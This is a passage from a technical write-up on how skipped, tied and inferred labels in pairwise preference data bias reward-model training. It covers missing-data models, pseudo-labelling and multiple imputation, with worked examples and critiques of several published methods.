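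Assumptions narrow the range, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one contributes. For the 34 skippers, one might assume:

| Assumption about the skippers | A's share | Includes the true 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 64% | Yes |
| They favour A at least as much as the people who answered | 45% to 64% | Yes |
| At least a quarter of them prefer each response | 38.5% to 55.5% | No |
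| They split exactly like the people who answered | 45% | No |

Because 88% of the skippers prefer A, even the seemingly cautious assumption that at least a quarter of them prefer each response is false. Survey designers commonly make a stronger assumption and weight their data as if nonresponse were completely random, although *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls this implausible for people who decline a voluntary survey.

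The error won't always be as large as in this example. *Selection bias in students evaluation of teaching* found that the quality of a university course affected whether students were absent, and so whether they rated it. Adjusting for this barely changed the average ratings but substantially changed the course rankings. A small bias can reorder items with similar scores, and chatbots near the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores.

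### Modelling the unseen answers

In *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012) jointly model people's answers and which answers are missing. They treat all of a person's answers as one pattern. Three items make three comparisons and eight possible patterns, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each pattern a probability. A second model gives the probability that a particular set of answers is missing. This probability may depend on what the missing answers would have been.

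For example, suppose someone chooses A over B and A over C but skips B against C. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, the probability of choosing A twice and B over C is 0.30, and the probability of choosing A twice and C over B is 0.20. Suppose also that half the people with the first pattern skip only the question comparing B and C, while a tenth of those with the second do. The probability of the incomplete record is then 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.17. People who would have chosen B account for 0.15 of this, so there is an 88% chance that the missing answer was B.

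Statisticians call this a composite link, because the probability of one observable record is the sum of the probabilities of several hidden ones. Dittrich and Hatzinger compare it to blood groups in *Paired Comparison Preference Models*. People in group A may have inherited the A gene from both parents, or A from one and O from the other, so the group's frequency is the sum of the frequencies of these combinations.

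Dittrich and colleagues applied the model to a survey in which people compared five qualities of teachers. They found little evidence that answers were missing not at random. They also suggest that comparisons are usually missing either completely at random or not at random. The intermediate case, where missingness depends only on recorded information, may be more common in chatbot data, because developers can record the length of each response, the topic and the annotator.

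The method suits small sets of items because the number of possible patterns grows quickly. Five items produce ten comparisons, with 1,024 patterns of answers and 1,024 patterns of gaps. Ten items produce 45 comparisons and about 35 trillion patterns of answers, so a dataset with thousands of responses would need a different approach. The software package *prefmod* (Hatzinger and Maier, 2025) still includes models for both random and non-random gaps.

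Dittrich and Hatzinger found that answers in another survey were not missing at random. In 2010, 98 students in Vienna compared four hostile claims about migration, such as "foreigners increase crime rates" and "foreigners threaten our culture", and judged which was more likely. The researchers coded "can not say" as undecided and "refuse to say" as missing, so 85 of 588 answers were missing. They fitted one model in which refusals did not depend on the unseen answer and another in which they did. The second model had four more parameters and reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 1,018.5 to 978.7. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of more than 10. When the choice was between the welfare burden and the threat to culture, students who would have chosen welfare had an estimated 5.16 times the odds of refusing as students who would have chosen culture.

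### Why the votes cannot settle the question

The 66 votes and 34 skips in the earlier example fit several explanations perfectly.

| Annotators who prefer A | Skip rate among them | Skip rate among those who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 49% |
| 45% | 34% | 34% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% |
| 64% | 53% | 0% |

Every row predicts 30 votes for A, 36 for B and 34 skips. The data give two independent numbers for three unknowns, so no test on these data can distinguish the rows. Collecting more votes would only measure the same two numbers more precisely.

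*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) explains which assumptions about missing data researchers can test. They can refute the assumption that labels are missing completely at random, but they cannot test Rubin's version of missing at random. For instance, showing that annotators skip long responses more often than short ones would refute the first assumption. Researchers can test a stricter version of missing at random when two or more variables have missing values, but passing the test doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

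Dittrich and Hatzinger could test for non-random gaps in the migration survey only because they also assumed a particular model of the answers. Their fitted model has no terms that link a student's answers to different comparisons. The evidence about unseen answers therefore comes from how far the observed answers depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern. If they depart from it for some other reason, the misfit may look like selective refusal.

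Their estimates give some reason to suspect this. Refusals were apparently more common among students who would have chosen welfare over culture, culture over crime, and crime over welfare. This circular pattern rules out a simple explanation, such as reluctance to endorse one particular claim. However, the model adds two items' effects on refusal, and the direction of the effect depends on which item comes first in the researchers' list. With four or more items, reordering the list can therefore change the fit. The gaps may well be non-random, but the figure of 5.16 deserves little confidence.

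Careless answers cause a similar problem. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows users two responses and has them choose one. They point out that if one model gets 60% of the votes, it may truly win 60% of the time with fully attentive users, or always win with users who are only 20% attentive. They suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to distinguish these cases.

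### Follow-ups, recorded reasons and random assignment

Information from outside the original votes can help with skips too. A developer could follow up with a random half of the 34 skippers. If all 17 answered, about 15 would choose A, and the estimate of A's share would be 30% plus 15/17 of 34%, or 60%. The small follow-up sample would add a standard error of about 3 points. If five of the 17 refused again, they would represent ten of the original skippers. Without assumptions about how those ten would vote, the range for A's share would be 10 points wide instead of 34. The follow-up question should still let people decline or call a tie.

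Recording why labels are missing also narrows the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this approach to an HIV survey in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved. It assumes that these gaps are unrelated to HIV status but allows the others to be related. In the voting example, suppose ten of the 34 skips happened because the page failed to load. If those failures were random, the developer can leave them out. Of the remaining 90 people, 30 voted for A and 24 have unknown preferences, so A's share is between 33% and 60%.

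The answer options given to annotators determine which reasons for a missing label appear in the data. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". This separates equally good responses from the rest, but "Both bad / cannot judge" combines a judgment about quality with an inability to judge. Splitting it into two options would be more informative.

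If a developer randomly assigns pairs to annotators, the labels for pairs that nobody saw are missing completely at random, but annotators can still skip the pairs they do see. To learn about those skips, the developer could offer a random half of the annotators a bonus for answering. Suppose the bonus halves both skip rates without changing anyone's preference. Out of 100 annotators with the bonus, 45 would vote for A, 38 would vote for B and 17 would skip. A's share of the votes would rise from 45% to 54%, which would show that the skips were related to preference. Detecting this change would take about 700 annotators in each group. The bonus would also narrow the possible range for A's true share to 45–62%.

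### Simulated annotators that skip

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences often use a program in place of human annotators. The program has access to the true reward at each moment and compares short clips of behaviour by their total reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added human-like irregularities to such programs, including skips and ties. Its program skips a pair if both clips' totals are below a threshold. Otherwise, it gives the pair a soft label of 0.5 if the totals differ by less than a second threshold.

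Lee and colleagues set the thresholds at a tenth of the average reward the robot currently earns over one clip, so the thresholds rise as the robot improves. If the robot earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 25 over a 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5. When it earns 800, the threshold is 4, so the program may skip a pair that it would have judged earlier.

Lee and colleagues call skipped pairs incomparable, as does the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The two clips are comparable in the philosophers' sense, though, because both have exact rewards on the same scale. The skip rule is closer to a "both responses bad" label.

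In experiments where a program labeled pairs of clips, skipping pairs and marking ties did little harm, while reversing a tenth of the answers often did considerable damage. When a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, both skipping and marking ties gave better results than perfect labels for every pair, possibly because comparing two clips of a robot falling over provides little information about walking. The results for skipping and ties may not apply to people, because the program's rule depends only on the better clip's total and not on which clip that is, so it cannot produce a flipped majority.

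Researchers still use these rules. *RIME* (2024) restates them for its own tests, and Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, apply skips, ties and three other irregularities together. There, both thresholds are a tenth of the average clip reward, and rewards are never negative. If two clips both fall below the skip threshold, they must also differ by less than the tie threshold, so every skipped pair would count as a tie if the program checked for ties first.

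Suppose the average is 4, so both thresholds are 0.4, and two clips have totals of 0.35 and 0.05. The program discards the pair. If it ran the checks in reverse order, it would label the pair 0.5. If it had to choose using Kim and Choi's formula for noisy choices, it would pick the better clip 97% of the time, before they add random mistakes.

Treating a skip as a tie therefore assumes that people skip mainly because the responses are close. In the flipped-majority example, coding the 34 skips as 0.5 would give A 47% of the total, still short of a majority. In the migration survey, treating refusals as ties would raise the share of undecided answers from 25% to 36%, because it would count students who refused to reveal a choice as having none.

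## Filling in missing labels to enlarge a dataset

Human comparisons are expensive. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, put the cost of an expert comparison at up to 10 to 30 dollars, while language models can write unlabelled responses very cheaply. Some developers therefore use a model to fill in missing labels, which statisticians call imputation. Machine learning papers usually call the resulting inferred labels "pseudo-labels". The procedure has four steps:

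1. Fit a model, such as a reward model, to the pairs that people have judged.
2. Use the model to predict the answer for each unlabelled pair.
3. Choose what to write into the dataset for each prediction.
4. Train a model on the human and inferred labels together.

In self-training, developers repeat steps 2 to 4 with the newly trained model. The examples below assume ignorable missingness, because a model fitted to biased votes would copy the bias into the inferred labels.

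### Four ways to fill in a label

Suppose annotators must pick a winner, and a model gives the first response a 60% chance of winning in each of 1,000 unlabelled pairs. If the model is calibrated, annotators would pick the first response in about 600 of them.

| What the developer writes in | Resulting labels | First response's share | Labels an annotator would contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier winner | 1,000 for the first | 100% | About 400 |
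| The probability, as a soft label | 0.6 for every pair | 60% | No winner named |
| A random draw from the prediction | About 600 for the first, 400 for the second | 60% | About 480 |
| The likelier winner, if its probability is at least 0.8 | None | None | None |

Labelling each pair with the likelier winner produces about 400 wrong labels even though the model is calibrated. The errors all favour the first response, so they wouldn't average out in a larger dataset. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response in every pair, every label matches the majority's choice, but the labels make a 60–40 split look unanimous.

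When annotators split 60/40, filling in a missing label with a random draw gets more individual labels wrong than always choosing the majority label, because the draw matches an annotator's answer only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. But random draws preserve the split, which matters more for estimating preference strength. Multiple imputation repeats the draws to create several completed datasets.

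The cutoff of 0.8 rejects all 1,000 pairs. It would accept pairs predicted at 0.9, and only about a tenth of their labels would be wrong. But the dataset would gain only pairs with strong predicted preferences, and the labels would make each preference look unanimous. The cutoff therefore reduces errors but exaggerates preference strength, as dropping ties and "slightly better" judgments can.

### Training a model on its own predictions

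When a model predicts p and the soft label is q, the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward difference d is p − q. If the model's own prediction of 0.6 becomes the label, the derivative is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The loss is 0.67, but no change in d would reduce it, so training on any number of such pairs does not change the model.

Old soft labels do have an effect once something else changes the model. If new human labels move a prediction from 0.6 to 0.4, training on the old label of 0.6 pushes it back up. A developer who keeps inferred labels in the dataset should therefore recompute them after adding human ones.

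If the developer instead names the first response the winner, q = 1 and the rate is −0.4, so training raises d. The table shows what happens if each training step changes d by the size of this rate.

| Step | d | Predicted chance that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.83 |

After four steps the pair would pass a cutoff of 0.8, though nobody has judged it. If the original prediction was wrong, training has strengthened the mistake, a problem researchers call confirmation bias.

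A cutoff slows this process but doesn't stop it, since training on a named winner still pushes a prediction of 0.85 upwards. The cutoff also selects labels that agree with the model's existing predictions, so any improvement in accuracy must come from how training on these pairs changes the model's predictions for other pairs.

### False precision and multiple imputation

Inferred labels can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose people have compared chatbots A and B on 200 prompts, and A won 120 times. A's win rate is 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 0.035. The developer then infers labels for 800 more prompts and calculates the standard error as if people had judged all 1,000, which makes it too small.

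| Treatment of the 800 prompts | A's share | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.60 | 0.035 |
| Name A the winner every time | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Use a soft label of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Multiple imputation, many datasets | 0.60 | 0.035 |

The soft labels give the right share but make the standard error too small. The 95% interval shrinks from 0.53–0.67 to 0.57–0.63, even though all the evidence still comes from 200 human answers. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true share only about 62% of the time.

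Donald Rubin's method of multiple imputation corrects this. The developer first draws a plausible value for A's true share from the posterior, such as 0.57, then draws 800 answers that each have a 57% chance of favouring A. Repeating both draws produces several completed datasets. Rubin's rules take the average of their estimates and calculate its variance, which is the square of the standard error:

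total variance = average variance within a dataset + (1 + 1/m) × variance between the estimates

Here m is the number of completed datasets. Suppose m is 5 and the estimates of A's share are 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64. The average variance within a dataset is 0.00024, and the variance between the five estimates is 0.00100. The total variance is 0.00024 + 1.2 × 0.00100 = 0.00144, so the standard error is 0.038. With many datasets, the standard error would approach 0.035, the value from the human labels alone.

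The first draw is essential. If the developer used 0.60 as A's share every time, the datasets would differ too little and the standard error would be about 0.021.

In this example, multiple imputation takes extra work to reproduce the original answer. It is more useful when incomplete records contain information that predicts the missing label, such as the length of the responses. Developers could also train a separate reward model on each completed dataset and see how much the models' predictions vary. Pooling the draws to train one model would lose that variation, as using a soft label does.

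### Where new information can come from

A second model can add information if it has learned something the first hasn't. If it predicts 0.9 for a pair where the first model predicts 0.6, training the first model on 0.9 as a soft label raises d. The second model might have been trained on other annotators' answers or contain more information about the subject. Two similar models fitted to the same 200 labels would probably make many of the same mistakes.

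The unlabelled responses can help too. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 unlabelled programs into two groups, which happen to be programs that run and programs that crash. A few human judgments between the groups would then help label thousands of pairs. But if the clearest groups were long and short programs, the same procedure could add labels that reflect a preference for length that people don't have.

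When prompts share structure, a judgment on one pair can help predict the judgment on another. For example, people who prefer a polite reply when a customer complains about a late parcel probably also prefer one when the complaint is about a late train. A model that uses this shared structure already does so when it is fitted to the human labels, so training it on its own predictions adds nothing. Those predictions could still help a different model that treats every prompt separately.

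### Semi-supervised reward modelling

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on language models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. Their reward model reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the letter A or B, with the probability of that letter as its confidence. They combined eight public datasets, about 700,000 comparisons in total, and hid all but 175,000 of the labels for Gemma 2B and all but 43,750 for Llama 3 8B.

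In each of three rounds, the current model predicted a winner for every unlabelled pair. The researchers kept predictions with a probability of at least 0.8 and trained the model on these and the original labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Stage | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained on the labels kept | 52.4% | 68.8% |
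| After round 1 | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After round 2 | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After round 3 | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| Trained on all original labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

Llama closed 88% of the gap between using a sixteenth of the labels and using them all, and Gemma closed 76% of its gap. These gains are large, but the inferred labels may not account for all of them, because each round also trained the model on the original labels again. The benefit depends on how scarce labels are. He and colleagues chose a sixteenth for Llama because starting with a quarter left little room for improvement.

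Gemma's accuracy on the benchmark's difficult chat questions was lower than its average. It was 50.0% before preference training, 36.0% after training on the labels kept and 35.7% after round 3, so self-training did not improve a category in which the model was already worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute the low score to a conflict between the ordinary chat questions, which favour longer responses, and the difficult ones, which favour simpler responses.

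The researchers also report that self-training improved Gemma's calibration. Its probabilities were too close to 0.5 before the first round and closer to the actual rates after three rounds. Training on named winners pushes probabilities away from 0.5, which should help an underconfident model but could make a calibrated one overconfident.

Self-training also helped beyond RewardBench, when Gemma reward models labeled data for training a chatbot with direct preference optimization. The chatbot scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench with the self-trained reward model and 1.76 with the earlier one, though both scores are poor.

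### SSPO and confirmation bias

Lee and colleagues' method, SSPO, uses single responses instead of unlabelled pairs. It defines a response's reward as the language model's average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by a constant. It uses the labelled pairs to estimate how rewards are distributed among winners and among losers, and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses. It labels a single response as winning if its reward is above the threshold and losing if it is below. The training loss compares each single response with an imaginary one whose reward equals the threshold.

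Using one threshold for all prompts is questionable, because comparing responses to the same prompt cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. A good poem is less predictable than a correct multiplication table, so its average log probability may be lower. SSPO could then label a good poem as losing just because the prompt asked for a poem.

The researchers prove that if the average rewards of winners and losers are far enough apart, then with high probability some threshold separates every winner from every loser. For a 95% guarantee with 611 labelled pairs and equal spreads, the averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. The theorem therefore provides little support for the labels early in training, when the researchers found that the reward distributions of winners and losers overlapped substantially.

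Lee and colleagues guard against confirmation bias in two ways. Training starts with all the weight on the labelled pairs and gradually shifts it towards the inferred labels. The method also keeps re-estimating the threshold from the labelled pairs and smooths the threshold's changes.

The first defence weakens as training continues. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses, the labelled pairs' share of the weight can fall to 2.9%. By then, mistakes in the inferred labels may have a large effect. Lee and colleagues show that the rewards of winners and losers move apart during training, but this could also happen if the model were growing more confident in wrong labels. Comparing the inferred labels with human judgments of the same responses would be a better test.

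The main experiment trained language models on 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback, plus single responses from the UltraChat dataset. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Model and labelled pairs | SSPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 611 pairs | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 6,113 pairs | 30.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, 611 pairs | 14.8% | 14.9% |
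| Llama 3 8B, 6,113 pairs | 20.7% | 16.7% |

The results for Mistral are impressive, but the Llama result with 611 pairs contradicts the researchers' claim that SSPO consistently beats every alternative. Shifting the weight gradually also added little. Mistral scored 26.0% and 29.3% when each kind of data had half the weight throughout training.

The UltraChat responses may have helped more than their inferred labels did. In one example, the trained model explains how to sew on a button in numbered steps, like an UltraChat response that SSPO had labelled as winning. Retraining with the inferred labels shuffled would show how much the labels contribute.

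A smaller experiment illustrates the risk of confirmation bias. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples. With 10 correctly labelled pairs, SSPO's accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 76.2% for the best alternative. The researchers then reversed half the labels, so that on average the pairs gave no information about which words were better. SSPO still scored 75.7% with 10 pairs, but only 56.3% with 100.

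Lee and colleagues interpret this as robustness to wrong labels, but useless labels cannot explain a score of 75.7%. The score may be due to chance, or GPT-2 may already have assigned higher probabilities to short, common words and self-training may have strengthened that tendency. In the second case, the same process would have reduced accuracy if the correct preference had been for long words.

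### LEASE

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies imputation to simulated robots. It starts with 100 labelled pairs of movement clips and a larger collection of unlabelled movements. A model trained on the unlabelled movements predicts what the robot will do next and generates new clips from these predictions. The model therefore adds information about possible movements that the 100 labels do not contain.

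Three reward models, all fitted to the 100 labels, then predict which clip in each new pair is better. LEASE labels the more likely winner as better only if the average predicted probability for that clip exceeds a cutoff and the three predictions are close together. The cutoff was 0.85 for walking and running tasks and 0.95 for robotic-hand tasks.

The researchers checked the inferred labels against the true rewards on three tasks with the robotic hand. Accuracy was 87.4% with both filters, 86.0% with only the probability cutoff, 85.1% with only the agreement filter and 85.4% with neither. The reward models were overconfident, since calibrated models would have been right more than 95% of the time at a cutoff of 0.95. Agreement between the models was also poor evidence of accuracy, perhaps because models fitted to the same 100 labels can make the same mistakes.

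Liu and colleagues report that adding unfiltered labels made the reward model less accurate than training on the 100 labels alone. The next table shows how well the robots performed, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. CQL and IQL are two algorithms that learn to control a robot from recorded data.

| Labels | Movement, CQL | Movement, IQL | Hand, CQL | Hand, IQL |
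|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 original | 64.5 | 77.9 | 63.0 | 70.1 |
| 100 original | 59.4 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 67.1 |
| 100 original plus inferred | 64.4 | 66.4 | 61.5 | 71.3 |

Crowd workers labelled the movement tasks, and a program labelled the hand tasks. With CQL, the inferred labels appear to replace 1,900 human ones on the movement tasks. But about 70% of that gain comes from one walking task, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18.1 over three runs. With IQL, the inferred labels closed only about a tenth of the gap. The tests with human labels therefore give weak support for using inferred labels instead of collecting more human ones.

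Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the reward model's error. One term in the bound shrinks as the total number of human and inferred labels grows. Another is proportional to the error rate of the inferred labels, so adding more labels of the same quality does not reduce it.

### Borrowing comparisons in dueling bandits

A dueling bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses two options to show someone, to find the best option in few questions. For each pair, it estimates the chance that one option wins, with a confidence interval. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) also uses answers about similar pairs to make these estimates. If someone prefers one thriller to one romance, for example, the program can count this as partial evidence about another thriller and another romance.

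Each direct answer has a weight of 1, and each borrowed answer has a weight w between 0 and 1. The width of the interval is proportional to √n / S, where n is the total number of answers and S is the sum of their weights. The table applies this formula to 200 direct answers and 800 borrowed ones.

| Weight of each borrowed answer | Width compared with 200 direct answers alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
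| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 |

Unlike ordinary self-training, this method can make an estimate less certain when the borrowed answers are only weakly relevant. A borrowed answer can never count for more than a direct one. The borrowed answers also come from real comparisons of other pairs, so they can add information about the pair being estimated.

The method is most vulnerable to errors in the weights. Wang and colleagues first group similar options, then ask the user or a language model how closely their comparisons are related. If the language model wrongly gives every borrowed answer a weight of 1, the interval is less than half its proper width. They argue that such errors matter less as direct answers accumulate, but borrowing is also less necessary by then.

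Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which measures how far the options shown fall short of the best one. With 100 options in ten groups of ten, the main factor in the bound falls from 100² to 10² if borrowed answers are as good as direct ones. The formula then divides by the lowest weight, so a single weight of 0.01 would cancel the improvement. They therefore recommend borrowing only from closely related pairs. They report competitive results on several benchmarks, including sushi rankings from 5,000 people and car rankings from 60.

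### Creating new pairs in embedding space

Some methods create new labelled pairs instead of filling in labels for existing ones. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) does this with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Its method, LENS, compresses the embeddings of a preferred and a rejected response, adds small random changes and expands the results into new embeddings. It assumes that variants of the preferred response are better than variants of the rejected one.

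The new label is therefore inherited from a human judgment rather than predicted for an unlabelled pair. The new embeddings have no accompanying text, so an annotator cannot check the label. As written, the pairing formula would also allow a preferred response to one prompt to be labelled better than a rejected response to another, although no annotator compared them.

Tao and colleagues prove that the new pair's reward difference is at least the original difference minus an amount that depends on the random changes and compression errors. If that amount is 0.5, a pair with an original difference of 2 keeps its winner, but a pair with an original difference of 0.3 may not. So the inherited labels are least reliable for close pairs, including those that annotators might have called ties.

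The researchers started with 1,000 pairs and trained reward models to choose the best of 16 responses. They scored the chosen responses with another reward model, Skywork. In the comparison method, a language model wrote new responses and a well-trained reward model labeled them.

| Training data | HH-RLHF, new text | HH-RLHF, LENS | Summaries, new text | Summaries, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 1.49 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
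| Enlarged 2 times | 1.57 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Enlarged 4 times | 1.78 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| Enlarged 8 times | 1.93 | 2.20 | 1.23 | 1.48 |

LENS produced higher scores than new text at every level of enlargement and generated its pairs 18 times faster. Enlarging HH-RLHF eight times with embeddings drawn from a simple bell curve instead lowered the score from 1.43 to 0.94, so the way LENS creates variants seems important. The improvement with LENS is evidence that its variants are useful for training, but agreement with Skywork is only an indirect measure of what people prefer.

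### Human labels and ties in the experiments

Several of these experiments used no human labels, and most relied on automatic measures of success.

| Study | Original labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Human choices mixed with GPT-4 scores | RewardBench and GPT-4 |
| Lee and colleagues, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |
| Liu and colleagues, movement | Crowd workers' choices | Robot's true reward |
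| Liu and colleagues, hand | Choices based on the true reward | Robot's true reward |
| Wang and colleagues, sushi and cars | Human rankings | Finding the best option |
| Tao and colleagues | Human choices | Skywork and GPT-4 |

Lee and colleagues describe their labelled pairs as human judgments, but the labels behind their main result came from GPT-4. That result concerns how well a small number of GPT-4's preferences can be extended to a larger dataset, as judged by another version of GPT-4.

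None of the methods infers ties. Wang and colleagues define the problem so that a person can call two options equivalent, but their algorithm records only a winner and a loser. The other methods either produce a winner and a loser or label a single response as winning or losing.

A model such as Rao and Kupper's could predict ties, but filling in each missing label with the most likely outcome would usually leave out the ties. With d = 1 and ν = 1.5, annotators would call about 159 of 1,000 pairs tied, but this method would record all 1,000 as wins for the first response. Drawing labels at random from the model's probabilities would produce about the right number of ties, and a soft label could record the probability of each of the three outcomes.

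A cutoff of 0.8 would be even less suitable for ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, no pair can have an 80% chance of a tie unless ν is at least 9, so at lower values the cutoff would admit only pairs with a predicted winner. Adding 800 such pairs to a dataset of 200 human labels, 32 of them ties, would reduce the tie rate from 16% to about 3%, even if annotators would have called many of the new pairs equal.

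## When a label nobody gave is treated as a human judgment

If a dataset stores human and inferred labels in the same column, people who use it later will mistake a model's predictions for people's choices. The argument for treating the two alike has three premises:

1. The annotator has a preference about the pair, even if they never stated it.
2. A model fitted to the pairs people answered also holds for the pairs they didn't answer.
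3. Whoever uses the label needs only an accurate prediction of the preference.

The argument is attractive because inferred labels are cheap and can cover people whom a developer couldn't afford to ask. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset about offensive language, has 45,223 texts and 304 annotators, but only three annotations per text. Recording every annotator's view of every text would take 13.7 million labels, about 100 times the number collected. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out that a sparse dataset misses the perspective of anyone who didn't label a given text, and they propose predicting the missing labels.

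### Whether there is a preference to predict

Assuming that people have a preference they haven't stated is safest when one response is clearly better. For example, almost anyone would prefer a correct answer about spiders' legs to a wrong one, whether or not a developer asks them.

Ties can hide preferences too, as with the equally rated pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model acting as a judge. When the judge scored responses separately, it used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the same responses directly, 3.9% tied. A reference standard favoured one response in 3,662 of the pairs tied on separate scores, and the direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on these. But the model's ties came from a coarse scale, whereas a human annotator who declares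 a tie has already compared the responses directly.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether even the labels that annotators do give always reflect a preference. They distinguish four kinds of answer, illustrated here with scores one annotator gave the same response on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example |
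|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
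| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgments about clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

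Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. Among 683 pairs in which the same annotator rated two nearly identical items, 136 (20%) had ratings that differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were the same. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. The 57% rate of non-attitudes (25 of 44) comes from cases already selected for inconsistency, so it is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are in general. The researchers also define a non-attitude as an unstable rating of content that gives no basis for a preference, so their finding that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude is close to true by definition.

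One of the PRISM figures is hard to believe. The reported average difference across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% must have differed by about 59 points or more on average, but the 44 identical cases differed by only 35 on average.

The evidence from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, depends less on classification. Annotators rated three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 under one wording and 0 under another. Three pairs of prompts are a small sample, but a gap that large is hard to explain if the annotator had a stable view of the request.

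The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. The scale's upper limit could produce the same pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that it is unknown whether filtering annotators this way improves reward models.

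These are also ratings rather than pairwise choices, so an annotator who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to an insult every time. The results are still a reason to repeat some comparisons before assuming that each label reflects a lasting preference. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, so inattention probably isn't the whole explanation. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a developer probably couldn't use an annotator's profile to identify the missing labels for which the annotator has no preference.

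Unstable answers can still be predictable. If someone would choose A in 75% of contexts, a soft label of 0.75 describes a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider training on it defensible. If the annotator has a non-attitude, a model might predict which button they would press, but the prediction would not describe a preference because the annotator has none.

### Predicted winners for ties and refusals

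A declared tie is an answer, so replacing it with a predicted winner overrules the annotator. Even if the replacement is meant to predict what the annotator would choose if they had to, it should take the tie into account. In Rao and Kupper's model with d = 1 and ν = 3, 73% of all annotators would pick the better response in a forced choice, but only 62% of those who would declare a tie if they could. A model that ignores the tie is therefore overconfident about the annotators whose answers it replaces. If an annotator was torn between usefulness and kindness, a forced choice might show only which of the two they were thinking about at that moment.

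In the Vienna migration survey, a model might use a student's other answers to predict how they would have answered a question they refused. Recording that prediction as the student's answer would create a false record even if the prediction were correct, because the student declined to answer. A developer can keep the prediction for analysis in a separate field next to the refusal.

### From people who answered to people who didn't

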